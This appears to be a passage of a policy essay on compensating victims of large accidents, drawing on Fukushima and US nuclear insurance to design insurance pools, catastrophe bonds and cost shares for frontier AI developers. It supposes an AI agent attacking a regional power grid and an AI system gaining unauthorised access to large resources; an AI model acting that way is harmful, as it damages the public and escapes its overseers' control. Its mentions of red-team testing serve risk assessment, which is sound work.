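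There is also strong evidence that the standard amounts were too low. In March 2022, Japan's Supreme Court let stand several judgments that awarded groups of residents more than the guidelines provided. The committee responded that December with a fifth supplement to the guidelines, which increased payments for about 1.48 million people. By the end of May 2026, about 1.37 million had received the extra money or were about to, according to TEPCO's *中間指針第五次追補等を踏まえた追加賠償の対応状況* (2026). It took 11 years and a series of lawsuits to correct the amounts, although most of the people who benefited had not sued.

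The other 110,000 or so include people who have moved, and families in which the registered head of the household has died. To find them, TEPCO has advertised in newspapers and on television and opened 41 temporary advice desks. It says it will not automatically reject late claims.

TEPCO is still receiving claims. Its totals rose by about 37,000 claims and ¥140 billion in payments between April 2025 (*Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage*, 2025) and May 2026. Some losses began long after the accident. In August 2023 TEPCO started to release treated water from the plant into the sea, and some governments banned or restricted imports of Japanese seafood. By late May 2026 TEPCO had paid ¥91 billion over the release, mostly for damage from import bans, according to its *ALPS処理水放出に関する賠償の取り組み状況* (2026). The roughly 1,100 payments averaged ¥83 million each.

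### Mediation and the courts

TEPCO decides claims against itself, so victims who disagree with its decisions need another body to turn to. The state mediation centre had received 32,426 cases by the end of July 2026, fewer than one for every hundred claims to TEPCO. Of the 31,686 it had closed, 79 percent ended in a full settlement, and claimants withdrew 12 percent. The settlements totalled about ¥367 billion, an average of nearly ¥15 million each. Mediation seems to have worked well for larger disputes that standard payments did not resolve.

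The weakness of mediation is that either side can refuse the proposed settlement. The town of Namie applied on behalf of about 15,000 residents in 2013, and the mediators proposed an extra ¥50,000 a month for each of them. TEPCO repeatedly refused, although it had promised to respect mediators' proposals, and the mediation centre gave up in 2018. Hundreds of the residents had died by then. An AI fund could avoid this by making a mediator's award binding on the fund but not on the victim. The fund would sometimes pay too much, but it could not keep refusing awards while claimants died.

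Thousands of residents also sued the state for failing to make TEPCO build better tsunami defences. In June 2022, after high courts had disagreed, the Supreme Court ruled for the state by three judges to one. The majority reasoned that officials could only have told TEPCO to prepare for the expected tsunami, and that those defences would probably not have prevented the accident because the actual tsunami was much larger. Later judgments have generally followed this ruling. The state therefore owes no damages, although it advances nearly all the money for compensation.

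Shareholders brought a separate case on TEPCO's behalf against its former directors. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about ¥13.3 trillion for putting off tsunami defences despite an official warning about large earthquakes. The Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment in June 2025, finding that the warning had not been reliable enough to make the directors liable. The shareholders said they would appeal. The award would have gone to TEPCO rather than to the victims, and no individual could have paid it.

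Both cases depended on what people should have foreseen, and courts spent years on that question. Residents who claimed compensation from TEPCO did not have to prove that the company should have foreseen the accident, because its liability was strict.

In 2018 the Diet revised the Act in light of these experiences. Operators must now publish in advance how they would handle claims, and the state can lend them money for provisional payments. But the required security is still ¥120 billion.

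### 400,000 claims after an attack on a power grid

Suppose an AI agent attacks a regional power grid in January, and 360,000 homes and 39,000 businesses have no electricity for six days. Another 1,000 claims come from people who suffered a serious injury or lost a relative. With made-up amounts, the fund would owe:

| Claimants | Claims | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 360,000 | $500 | $180 million |
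| Businesses | 39,000 | $20,000 | $780 million |
| Injured or bereaved people | 1,000 | $500,000 | $500 million |
| All | 400,000 | $3,650 | $1.46 billion |

Households make up 90 percent of the claims but receive only 12 percent of the money, so they should get a standard award. The fund could pay $100 for each full day without power after the first, or $500 for a six-day outage. The grid company's meters show which homes lost electricity and for how long, which is a much better guide to each household's loss than whether the home was within 20 kilometres of a reactor.

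Standard awards save claims staff a lot of time. If every claim took four hours, staff would need 1.6 million hours, or two years for 500 people who each work 1,600 hours a year. If household claims took six minutes and other claims still took four hours, the total would fall to 196,000 hours, about three months for the same staff.

Some households would claim for losses they did not have. If 5 percent of the household money went to such claims, the fund would lose $9 million. Checking every household claim in person, at perhaps $50 each, would cost $18 million and delay everyone. The fund should instead check business claims in detail, because a single false one could cost more than a hundred household awards.

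A standard amount will be too low for some people, so a household that had to replace medicine or repair burst pipes should be able to claim more with receipts. The fund should also review the amounts after a year and pay any increase automatically to everyone who qualifies, so that people without lawyers don't have to wait for others to win in court.

**Interim payments** are harder to arrange than they were in Japan, because nobody doubted where the radiation came from. The panel that certifies events might take its full 90 days to decide whether an AI model caused the blackout. The fund could pay households within two weeks if the panel found early signs of AI involvement, and pay businesses a quarter of their estimated loss. If the panel later decided that AI was not involved, the government would reimburse the fund and households would keep the money. For both groups together, this would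 put at most $375 million at risk:

$180 million + 0.25 × $780 million = $375 million

The fund also needs an administrator in place before a catastrophe. A frontier developer may have no office in the affected region and no experience of handling claims, and it would have an interest in paying little. Fukushima's residents likewise had to deal with a company that mainly supplied Tokyo. The fund could hire an independent claims firm, pay it a yearly retainer, and test its forms and computer systems in exercises. The firm should have agreements with grid companies to obtain meter records within days. It could then credit most household awards to electricity bills without waiting for applications. Tenants whose landlord pays the bill would need a separate form, and the firm would have to keep looking for people who moved away.

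The fund would also need mediators. If claimants went to mediation as often as they did in Japan, there would be about 3,300 cases. Most would probably involve businesses and injured people, for whom standard awards work less well.

Finally, the fund needs **credit**, because developers' contributions may arrive more slowly than claims. Suppose it has $500 million in insurance and cash, and developers owe the other $960 million in four yearly payments of $240 million. It would have $740 million in the first year, barely half of what it owes. To pay everyone that year, it would have to borrow:

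$1,460 million − $740 million = $720 million

If it repaid the loan from the next three contributions, at 5 percent interest on the remaining balance, the interest would be:

0.05 × ($720 million + $480 million + $240 million) = $72 million

Developers should pay the interest in addition to their contributions. If it came out of the $960 million, victims would lose 5 percent of their compensation.

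The fund should arrange the loan before any accident, while lenders have time to examine the developers' finances. Japan could arrange credit after Fukushima because the state was the lender and expected utilities to have paying customers for decades. A bank would be less confident that today's frontier developers will still be earning money in four years, so it would probably require collateral or a government guarantee. Banks could supply $720 million on those terms. If the same attack hit 40 regions at once, the fund would owe $58 billion, and only a government could lend most of that quickly.

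## Making the fund reduce risk

Prompt payment helps the victims of an accident, but preventing the accident would help them more. Insurance can weaken prevention, because a firm that will not pay for the harm it causes has less reason to avoid it. An insurer can counter this by inspecting the firm, charging more for bad practice or refusing coverage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses the term *net regulatory effect* for cases where the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than the insurance encourages.

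Suppose an uninsured firm has a 1 percent chance of an accident each year, and insurance makes it less careful, which raises the chance to 1.3 percent. If the insurer's inspections then lower the chance to 0.8 percent, the insurance has made the public safer. If they lower it only to 1.1 percent, the inspections still reduce risk, but the public would have been safer without the insurance.

### Inspections, premiums and refunds

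ANI sends engineers to nuclear plants during design, construction and operation. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, they gather information for setting premiums, recommend ways to make losses rarer or smaller, and help investigate claims. Their visits supplement inspections by the NRC and by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a body the utilities run. Operators have good reason to follow the engineers' recommendations, because ANI is the only company that sells the liability insurance they need.

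The premium gives operators a weaker reason to reduce risk. ANI compares each reactor's radioactive releases, regulatory performance and abnormal events with those of the other reactors it insures, then applies a credit or charge to the premium. But Arceneaux and colleagues, whose account of ANI comes largely from ANI, report that size and location usually affect the premium most. An operator can do little to change either once the plant is running.

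The premium is also small compared with what a reactor earns. If a large reactor generates 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year and sells them at an assumed 4 cents each, its daily sales are:

8 billion × $0.04 ÷ 365 ≈ $0.88 million

The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. Even if a bad record doubled it, the extra charge would equal about 30 hours of lost electricity sales. The sales lost during a breakdown already give an operator a much larger financial reason to avoid one.

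ANI also returns money after years of low losses, through its *Industry Credit Rating Plan*. About 75 percent of each premium goes into a reserve that can pay only for claims and related expenses. Ten years later, ANI refunds part of the money, depending on the whole industry's claims record. In July 2018 it returned just over $53 million, or 92 percent of the reserve premiums from 2008. By then policyholders had received $782 million in total, about 62 percent of what they had paid into the reserve from 1957 to 2008. The insurers keep the investment income, which makes up about half of their earnings from these risks.

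At the 2018 rate, an operator that paid $1.1 million in 2025 would get back about $760,000 in 2035. Little of that would depend on its own conduct. If it prevented a $1 million claim and all 54 sites shared the saving equally, its refund would rise by less than $19,000.

The refunds are also a poor measure of reactor safety. Most claims have come from workers with a single exposure, or from neighbours who blamed a plant's normal releases for illness or damage. ANI returned only 21.5 percent of the reserve premiums from 1989, although no American reactor had a major accident in the following ten years. A plant could therefore lose part of its refund because of lawsuits elsewhere, and a near miss at the plant would not reduce the refund if it led to no claims.

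The reserve also reduces what the insurers have at stake. The premiums set aside from 2009 to 2017 totaled $640 million before claims, more than the $450 million that ANI then covered at one site. A full loss could have used up the utilities' refunds before costing the insurers much of their own capital. The plan makes ANI work partly like a mutual, with the utilities paying for each other's accidents.

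A careless operator owes the same retrospective premium per reactor as one with a perfect record. In 2019 ANI also charged every reactor the same $30,000 for running this second layer of coverage.

Equal shares do give owners a reason to watch each other, but not a strong one. Suppose each of the other 94 reactors has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that requires the full premium of $158 million. For the owner of one reactor, the expected cost is:

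94 × 0.00001 × $158 million ≈ $150,000 a year

Fear of closure is probably a stronger motive. If an accident elsewhere led regulators to shut a reactor for six months, its owner would lose about $160 million in sales, as much as the whole retrospective premium. Some such closures have lasted much longer. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut until 1985, and no reactor in Japan ran between September 2013 and August 2015.

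### What the utilities set up after Three Mile Island

American utilities founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, and the mutual insurer NEIL the following year. INPO inspects plants and spreads the practices of the best ones. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who can watch a control room at work and recognise bad habits that a paperwork review would miss. INPO also rates each plant. It keeps the ratings from the public, but the utilities' chief executives find out how their plants compare, and few of them want their peers to see them ranked last.

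NEIL covers damage to the plants themselves, including the cost of cleaning up after an accident. Because the utilities own it, one member's carelessness costs the others money. NEIL also has a broader interest in preventing accidents than American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) does, since an accident can wreck a reactor without harming anyone off site. ANI now reinsures part of NEIL's property cover.

Three requirements together make INPO hard to ignore:

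1. The NRC requires every reactor site to carry cleanup insurance.
2. NEIL is the only insurer that provides this cover, according to the NRC.
3. NEIL requires its members to join INPO, as Trout notes.

A utility that left INPO could therefore lose the insurance its licence requires. Federal law makes membership nearly compulsory, even though INPO cannot fine anyone or close a plant.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1996), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, describes how the organisation used this position. Philadelphia Electric's managers had failed to act on INPO's warnings about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO normally kept its criticism confidential, but it now shared the warnings with the company's board and the NRC. The chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their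 jobs. Trout cites the case as evidence of INPO's power.

The warning to the board worked because directors could replace the managers who had ignored INPO. But private criticism had not fixed the plant before the NRC closed it, and the shutdown was costing the company money every day, which put pressure on the directors. So although the case is good evidence that peer review can strengthen a regulator, it only weakly supports using peer review instead of one.

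### How much credit insurers deserve

American reactors have become much safer since 1979. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that critical safety incidents have fallen by more than a factor of ten while each plant produces more energy, "in no small part thanks to insurers". *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, by the industry's trade association, NEI, lists the utilities' safety culture, the NRC, INPO and regulation based on measured risk among the causes, but not insurers.

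The NRC changed a great deal over the same period. After Three Mile Island it paid more attention to severe accidents, and in 1988 it asked every operator to look for weaknesses that could lead to one. A second round of studies, from 1991 to 1999, covered earthquakes, fires and other external events. Arceneaux and colleagues report that such examinations can find faults that are cheap to fix. Owners also had a growing commercial reason to avoid unplanned shutdowns, because many began selling their electricity in competitive markets.

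These influences are hard to separate because every plant was subject to all of them. A researcher would want to know whether plants with poor ratings or higher premiums improved faster than similar plants without them, but INPO's ratings are confidential. The liability pool issued its first policy to a reactor operator in September 1958, so it had been insuring reactors for 20 years when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Liability insurance was not enough to prevent the accident. INPO, backed by the NRC's requirements, is more likely to have made a difference.

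Trout also praises the insurers' pricing. In the 1970s they estimated one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years, while the latest government study at the time estimated one in 20,000. He considers the insurers' figure roughly right, and Three Mile Island soon seemed to confirm it. But American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core meltdown. If that is what the insurers meant by a serious incident, their rate implies about ten over that period. They may have been right about the reactors of the 1970s, before the improvements, but one accident is too little evidence that they could price the risk.

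### Would AI insurers do better?

Trout argues that a single AI pool would do more to reduce risk than competing insurers would. Suppose $10 million of safety research would reduce claims across the industry by $30 million. If five insurers share the market equally, each saves $6 million, so none of them will pay for the research alone. A pool that covers the whole industry saves the full $30 million, so it has a good reason to fund the research. It has the same reason to lobby for stricter rules. A pool can also give developers blunt advice, because no rival insurer can copy the advice and compulsory insurance stops developers from leaving for a more lenient insurer.

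Trout thinks the pool would also have to study how an AI catastrophe could happen, and expects it to monitor developers closely, because it would have no claims history to rely on. These are predictions about what a sensible insurer would do. ANI inspects plants, but its refund plan shows that even a monopoly may pass most of the savings from lower claims to its policyholders, which leaves it with less reason to pay for research.

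Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Sceptics point to insurers that failed to control careless customers, charged too little to win business, or encouraged firms to tick boxes and hide information. Competing insurers also struggle to agree on common safety rules. Much of this criticism concerns ordinary commercial insurers, and Trout notes that there is less dispute about mutuals.

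Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that lead firms to reduce the danger. Their paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), draws on the record of cyber insurance. Trout accepts part of their argument. Cyber insurers long relied on lengthy annual questionnaires in which customers described their own security. After a breach, some insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. This reduced the insurer's legal risk, but the customer did not learn how to prevent the next attack.

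Cyber insurers have since improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on certain controls, such as a second login step besides a password. Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable, which suggests that insurers price the risk well enough overall. But insurers can profit even as attacks become more common, as long as premiums keep up, so profits are weak evidence that customers are safer. Premiums based only on size and sector would still discourage AI developers from expanding risky activity, as Trout argues, but would not reward them for taking more care.

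Legislators can make it harder for insurers to rely on lawyers. Trout recommends requiring firms to disclose incidents and holding them liable regardless of fault, since evidence of negligence then matters much less. He cites workers' compensation, which made American employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s. Insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices also improved in those years, so the insurers' contribution is as hard to isolate as it is in nuclear power.

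### Frontier AI against the conditions

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a two-step test. It asks whether firms already have poor incentives, because insurance can do little good where they are careful enough without it. It then asks whether an insurer is likely to correct those incentives, which depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the market. Frontier AI does well on the first step and poorly on much of the second:

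| Condition | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor incentives to correct | shared reputation, limited assets | the same, plus a race for market share |
| Policyholders | few, mostly not direct rivals in 1979 | few, but fierce rivals |
| Risk | rare, severe, changes slowly | possibly catastrophic, changes within months |
| Insurer | specialised pool and mutual | no comparable body |
| Market | one seller for each required cover | competing start-ups and self-insurance |

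**Incentives.** Developers are racing for a market that could be worth trillions of dollars. A company that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, while its rivals can use much of what it learns. All of them would suffer if one caused an AI version of Three Mile Island, but each would prefer that the others pay to prevent it. Young companies also tend to neglect unlikely disasters. These problems justify outside pressure more strongly than developers' limited assets do, because limited assets matter less for the richest companies. A low liability cap would further weaken developers' incentives to prevent accidents.

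**Policyholders.** An insurer with only a handful of customers could study each one in depth, but developers know far more about their models than any insurer does. The largest developers can also avoid outside scrutiny by using a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Google and Microsoft already have captives. A captive is unlikely to refuse cover to its owner, so *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends a mandate that bars developers from relying on captives.

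Peer review would also be harder to copy than insurance. Most American utilities had their own territories in 1979, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers. An AI developer would have to let a competitor's engineers see its most valuable secrets. A better arrangement might be a permanent staff of inspectors who could not work for any developer for some years after leaving. Their criticism would embarrass a developer less than criticism from peers, but they could still report to its board.

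According to the article, insurance should help most with catastrophic harm to outsiders. Customers may abandon a product that harms them, but they have less reason to notice a danger to strangers. The pace of change in AI is a serious problem, though. A reactor may run for 40 years with the same basic design, while a developer can replace a model within months, so a yearly inspection could miss a whole generation of models.

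Trout responds that insurers can test AI much more cheaply than reactors, by paying experts to attack a live model and look for weaknesses. This is an advantage, since nobody can melt a reactor core as a test. But such a test only shows what a model can do under attack. To set a premium, an insurer must also estimate how often someone will succeed in the real world and how much damage will follow. The tests would be more useful for deciding which safeguards to require than for setting premiums.

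Trout prefers a mutual insurer that the developers own jointly and whose board no single company controls. He reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough insurance for lawsuits over harms much smaller than a catastrophe, so they have some reason to form a mutual. American law exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law but does not allow boycotts, and a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer.

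If the developers did not form a mutual, the government could require them to buy catastrophe cover and make insurers offer it through a joint pool like ANI. Trout expects higher premiums and more hostile relations under a pool than under a mutual. The largest gap in either arrangement is the lack of a legal requirement to insure. A utility expelled from NEIL would struggle to keep its reactors running, but a developer expelled from a voluntary mutual could keep training models. The mutual would need a law that made insurance a condition of training or releasing the most capable models.

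### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, has made an early attempt to combine a safety standard with insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, is for companies that sell or use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. To earn a certificate, a company has an auditor check its controls and lets testers try to make its agent misbehave. AIUC also uses the results when it prices insurance against the agent's failures.

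This arrangement improves on a questionnaire because somebody tests the system, and the certificate gives a cautious customer a reason to trust a young supplier. But AIUC both wrote the standard and sells the insurance, so it has an incentive to be strict, to reduce claims, and an incentive to be lenient, to attract more customers. Which is stronger depends largely on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself rather than passing to other insurers. Trout is a research fellow at the company, although he says he completed his research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it.

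AIUC-1 also deals mainly with ordinary business failures, such as an agent that leaks customer data or gives a false answer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that insurers have much less room to improve safety for such failures than for catastrophes, because customers already punish faulty products. The standard could still provide useful practice in testing AI systems and recording claims. But a certificate for a company's customer-service agent is little evidence that the developer of the underlying model can prevent a catastrophe.

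## Designing a fund for frontier AI

### What developers can buy in 2026

An AI developer that wants to insure against a catastrophe cannot buy nearly enough cover. Specialist AI insurers will cover one customer for at most $25 million to $50 million, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS. In October 2025 OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, bought through the insurance broker Aon. That would pay for 0.15 percent of a $200 billion loss.

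Insurers who specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said these companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". His business gives him an interest in drawing attention to the shortage.

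According to the Romanian news outlet Digi24, citing CNBC, Anthropic also warns investors in the documents for its planned share offering that its systems could cause more damage than the world's insurance industry has the money to cover. It adds that its existing policies may be too small and that it may be unable to insure some risks on reasonable terms. Companies list remote dangers in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is little evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It does imply that shareholders, not insurers, would bear most of the loss if one occurred. Anthropic has already agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own money, which is five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover.

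Ordinary business policies may soon cover less AI risk as well. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to exclude AI, and by April state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could void the defendant's cover by alleging that AI was involved. But fewer customers have lost cover than the filings suggest. AIG, for example, secured the option to exclude AI but says it has no plans to use it. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they impose AI exclusions, it will advise clients to go elsewhere.

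Insurers created a pool alongside their nuclear exclusions, but they are now writing AI exclusions without creating one. Those exclusions are not yet widespread, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents sits in policies that neither include nor exclude AI. If an AI catastrophe happened now, a court would have to decide what these policies meant, and some victims would then collect from insurers that had never charged for the risk.

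Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two American insurance law scholars, argued in May 2026 that concerns about AI's insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS grants that recent events partly support them. The insurer CFC, for instance, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry go further and call such warnings part of a campaign to sell new products.

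Customers do seem to want AI cover. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries. More than 90 percent saw a need for AI cover, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. However, respondents did not have to commit to buying it, and demand was highest among firms that had already had severe AI failures, which are the customers insurers least want.

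Abraham and Sharkey expect an insurance market to develop for everyday AI claims, and they are probably right. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominates recorded AI incidents and that lawsuits concentrate on intellectual property. Insurers can learn to price such claims as they accumulate. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and Jia and colleagues expect insurers to be as reluctant to offer high limits for AI as they were in the early days of cyber. Aon's Kevin Kalinich says that insurers cannot afford a single mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. A catastrophe fund should therefore leave everyday claims to the insurance market and cover only the losses that would overwhelm it.

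### Five proposals

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that private insurers pay for losses first, then a mutual owned by the frontier developers, and finally the government. Its 37 co-authors include staff of AIUC, Aon and the insurers QBE and Generali, as well as researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. They expect losses in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. As a rule of thumb, they treat losses above $50 billion as nearly uninsurable in private markets.

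CSIS describes their plan as roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The original gives $500 million and about $13 billion as the sizes of Price-Anderson's two layers, and the proportions in its diagram of the AI version are illustrative, according to a note. The AI figures therefore appear to come from the nuclear scheme, not from a calculation of what an AI catastrophe might cost.

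**A staged federal backstop.** CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar set of layers but wait to authorise the federal one until a national database of AI incidents provides enough information to set its size. CSIS cites Pool Re as a precedent. The British government helped set it up in 1993 after Irish Republican Army bombs in London drove reinsurers out of the terrorism insurance market. Pool Re began covering physical damage from cyberterrorism in 2018, so such a scheme can adapt to a digital risk. CSIS also wants the law to define a qualifying event in advance, which could help avoid disputes like the one between the drug company Merck and its insurers, who fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to a 2017 cyberattack, with about $1.4 billion at stake.

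Waiting for data would help little in estimating the largest losses, because the database will mostly record small incidents. Britain and the United States both set up their terrorism schemes after the attacks that made them necessary, and under CSIS's timetable an AI fund could easily come after a catastrophe too.

Both plans treat the government as the third layer of Price-Anderson, but large reactors lost their federal indemnity in 1982. An AI developer with a guaranteed layer of federal coverage would therefore get more public support than the owner of a large reactor does.

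*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and federal reinsurance for rare, larger disasters. The industry pool would stop at about the level of losses where the nuclear pool starts. Developers would share the cost of each other's routine failures, but taxpayers would cover catastrophes, so developers would have less reason to worry about a reckless competitor.

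*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes applying the Price-Anderson approach to emerging products, such as autonomous vehicles and tools that assess risk in health care, with its own pricing model and oversight. These products would usually injure a few people at a time. Abraham and Sharkey's objection is strongest here, because insurers can build up a claims record for such injuries without government support.

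**Shared residual liability.** In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that the other frontier developers pay whatever the liable one cannot. He takes the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay a failed competitor's policyholders. The liable developer would normally have to spend all its own money first, which preserves its incentive to be careful.

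Friedman sees a case for sometimes sparing the liable developer from bankruptcy, which could interrupt valuable safety work or let a less scrupulous company buy the developer's technology. The law could make other developers pay once damages passed a fixed amount or a percentage of what the liable developer could afford. To discourage recklessness, it could treat these payments as loans that the liable developer must repay.

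Friedman's plan would make much more private money available than the other plans, but it could also bankrupt companies that had done nothing wrong. If an accident cost $1 trillion and the liable developer could pay $400 billion, five other developers would owe the remaining $600 billion, or $120 billion each on average. The law would need to cap each company's share, as Price-Anderson does for reactor owners, but victims would then again be short of money for losses above the cap.

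| Proposal | Trigger | Who pays first | Industry pool | Contributors | State's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Underwriting the Agent Economy* | catastrophic losses from frontier AI | private insurers, about $500 million in CSIS's account | a mutual, low tens of billions in CSIS's account | frontier developers | covers losses above the pool |
| CSIS | an event that a named authority certifies | private insurers | payments collected after the event | the AI industry | reinsures losses above the industry's money, once data exist |
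| *Reinsuring AI* | rare disasters, for the federal tier | compulsory private insurance | recurring smaller losses only | the AI industry | reinsures catastrophes |
| *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* | harm from emerging AI products | similar to Price-Anderson | similar to Price-Anderson | similar to Price-Anderson | backs and oversees the insurance |
| Friedman | damages exceed what the liable developer can pay | the liable developer, normally with all it has | no fixed amount | all other frontier developers, according to risk | imposes the duty to pay |

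### Raising the money from investors

A *catastrophe bond* raises cash before an accident from investors who agree to lose it if the accident happens. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI:

1. A developer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds to investors.
2. The company keeps the investors' money in safe assets that it can sell quickly.
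3. The developer pays the investors a yearly return, much like an insurance premium.
4. If a defined catastrophe happens, the company releases some or all of the money to pay claims, and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends.

Investors want much more than their expected loss, because they could lose everything. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2 percent a year and an extra charge of four to six times that:

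2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the resulting $50 million would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. Those bonds would cover at most 0.25 percent of a $200 billion loss. The proposal suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if regulators required the bonds and investors came to trust them.

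At the same prices, a $20 billion bond would cost developers $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year, although the expected loss is only $400 million. In return, the cash would be ready before an accident and developers would not have to repay it. A fund could reasonably buy some of this protection, but relying entirely on catastrophe bonds would be very expensive.

Investors may also refuse to buy catastrophe bonds for AI. Hurricanes have little effect on share prices, whereas an AI catastrophe would probably make AI shares fall just as bondholders lost their money. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could offset this by betting against technology shares, but they would want a higher return to cover the cost of those bets. Developers also know far more about their models than investors do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover.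 AI Frontiers argues that a failure to sell the bonds would be a warning that the danger is greater than developers or regulators assume, though it could equally mean that investors could not judge the danger.

The definition of the catastrophe determines how quickly the bond pays. Court judgments are accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a large amount of resources, allows faster payment but may happen without causing a catastrophe. The proposal would set the money aside when the event occurs and release it after a court confirms liability. This protects investors from a false alarm, but victims still have to wait for the court. The fund could avoid that delay by using the expert panel that certifies other claims instead of a court.

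The AI Frontiers proposal would also charge careless developers more, based on an independent index of their safety practices. At the proposed scale, the surcharge would hardly matter to the largest developers. Doubling a $10 million yearly payment would cost a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue another 0.02 percent of it.

### A $20 billion pool

Suppose a legislature requires frontier developers to provide $20 billion between them. The amount is an assumption, chosen because it is close to the size of the American nuclear pool and within the range that CSIS describes. The same sum weighs very differently on the two industries:

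- **95 reactors:** $20 billion ÷ 95 ≈ $211 million each
- **six developers:** $20 billion ÷ 6 ≈ $3.3 billion each
- **five developers, if the liable one fails:** $20 billion ÷ 5 = $4 billion each

One developer's failure would therefore raise the others' shares by 20 percent.

The pool would pay for 13 attacks like the one on the regional power grid in the earlier example, which cost $1.46 billion. It would cover a third of the damage if the same attack hit 40 regions, and 10 percent of a $200 billion catastrophe. To cover all $200 billion, six developers would have to provide $33 billion each. The pool would therefore mainly provide fast, certain payment for the first claims. Victims of a larger accident would still depend on the liable developer's other assets and on the state.

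Equal shares are simple but hard on small companies. Suppose the six developers have combined revenue of $200 billion a year, which ranges from $70 billion at developer A to $5 billion at developer F. An equal share would take 5 percent of A's yearly revenue and 67 percent of F's. The legislature could instead divide the bill by revenue, by the computing power that each developer uses for training, or by the average of the two. With made-up figures, the shares in billions of dollars would be:

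| Developer | Equal | By revenue | By computing power | Average of revenue and computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.33 | 7.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| B | 3.33 | 6.50 | 3.00 | 4.75 |
| C | 3.33 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 4.50 |
| D | 3.33 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| E | 3.33 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| F | 3.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Rise in the others' shares if the largest payer fails | 20% | 54% | 43% | 43% |

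Weighted shares are easier for small developers to afford, but they make the pool depend more on its largest members. Under the revenue formula, if A failed, B alone would owe $10 billion, half of the pool.

Revenue measures what a developer can pay, while computing power is a rough guide to how dangerous its models could be. In the table, developer C trains very large models but has not yet earned much from them, so it would pay twice as much under a formula based on computing power as under one based on revenue. Averaging the two is a sensible compromise, because a formula based on revenue alone would undercharge a developer that spends heavily on powerful models before it sells them.

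Friedman would also count a model's parameters, but this is the weakest of his three measures. He warns that a safety rule based on a fixed number of parameters could soon miss smaller models that are just as dangerous, and a payment formula would have the same problem.

None of these measures rewards a company for being careful. Suppose auditors found that C had unusually good safeguards, and the fund cut C's weight by a fifth. C's share under the average formula would fall by about $730 million, from $4.5 billion to about $3.8 billion. If C pays only after a catastrophe, and the chance of one is 1 percent a year, the discount is worth about $7 million a year on average. If C has to pay in advance, it keeps the $730 million now and can earn a return on it every year. A safety discount is therefore much more effective in a fund that collects money before a catastrophe.

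### Where the pool could fail

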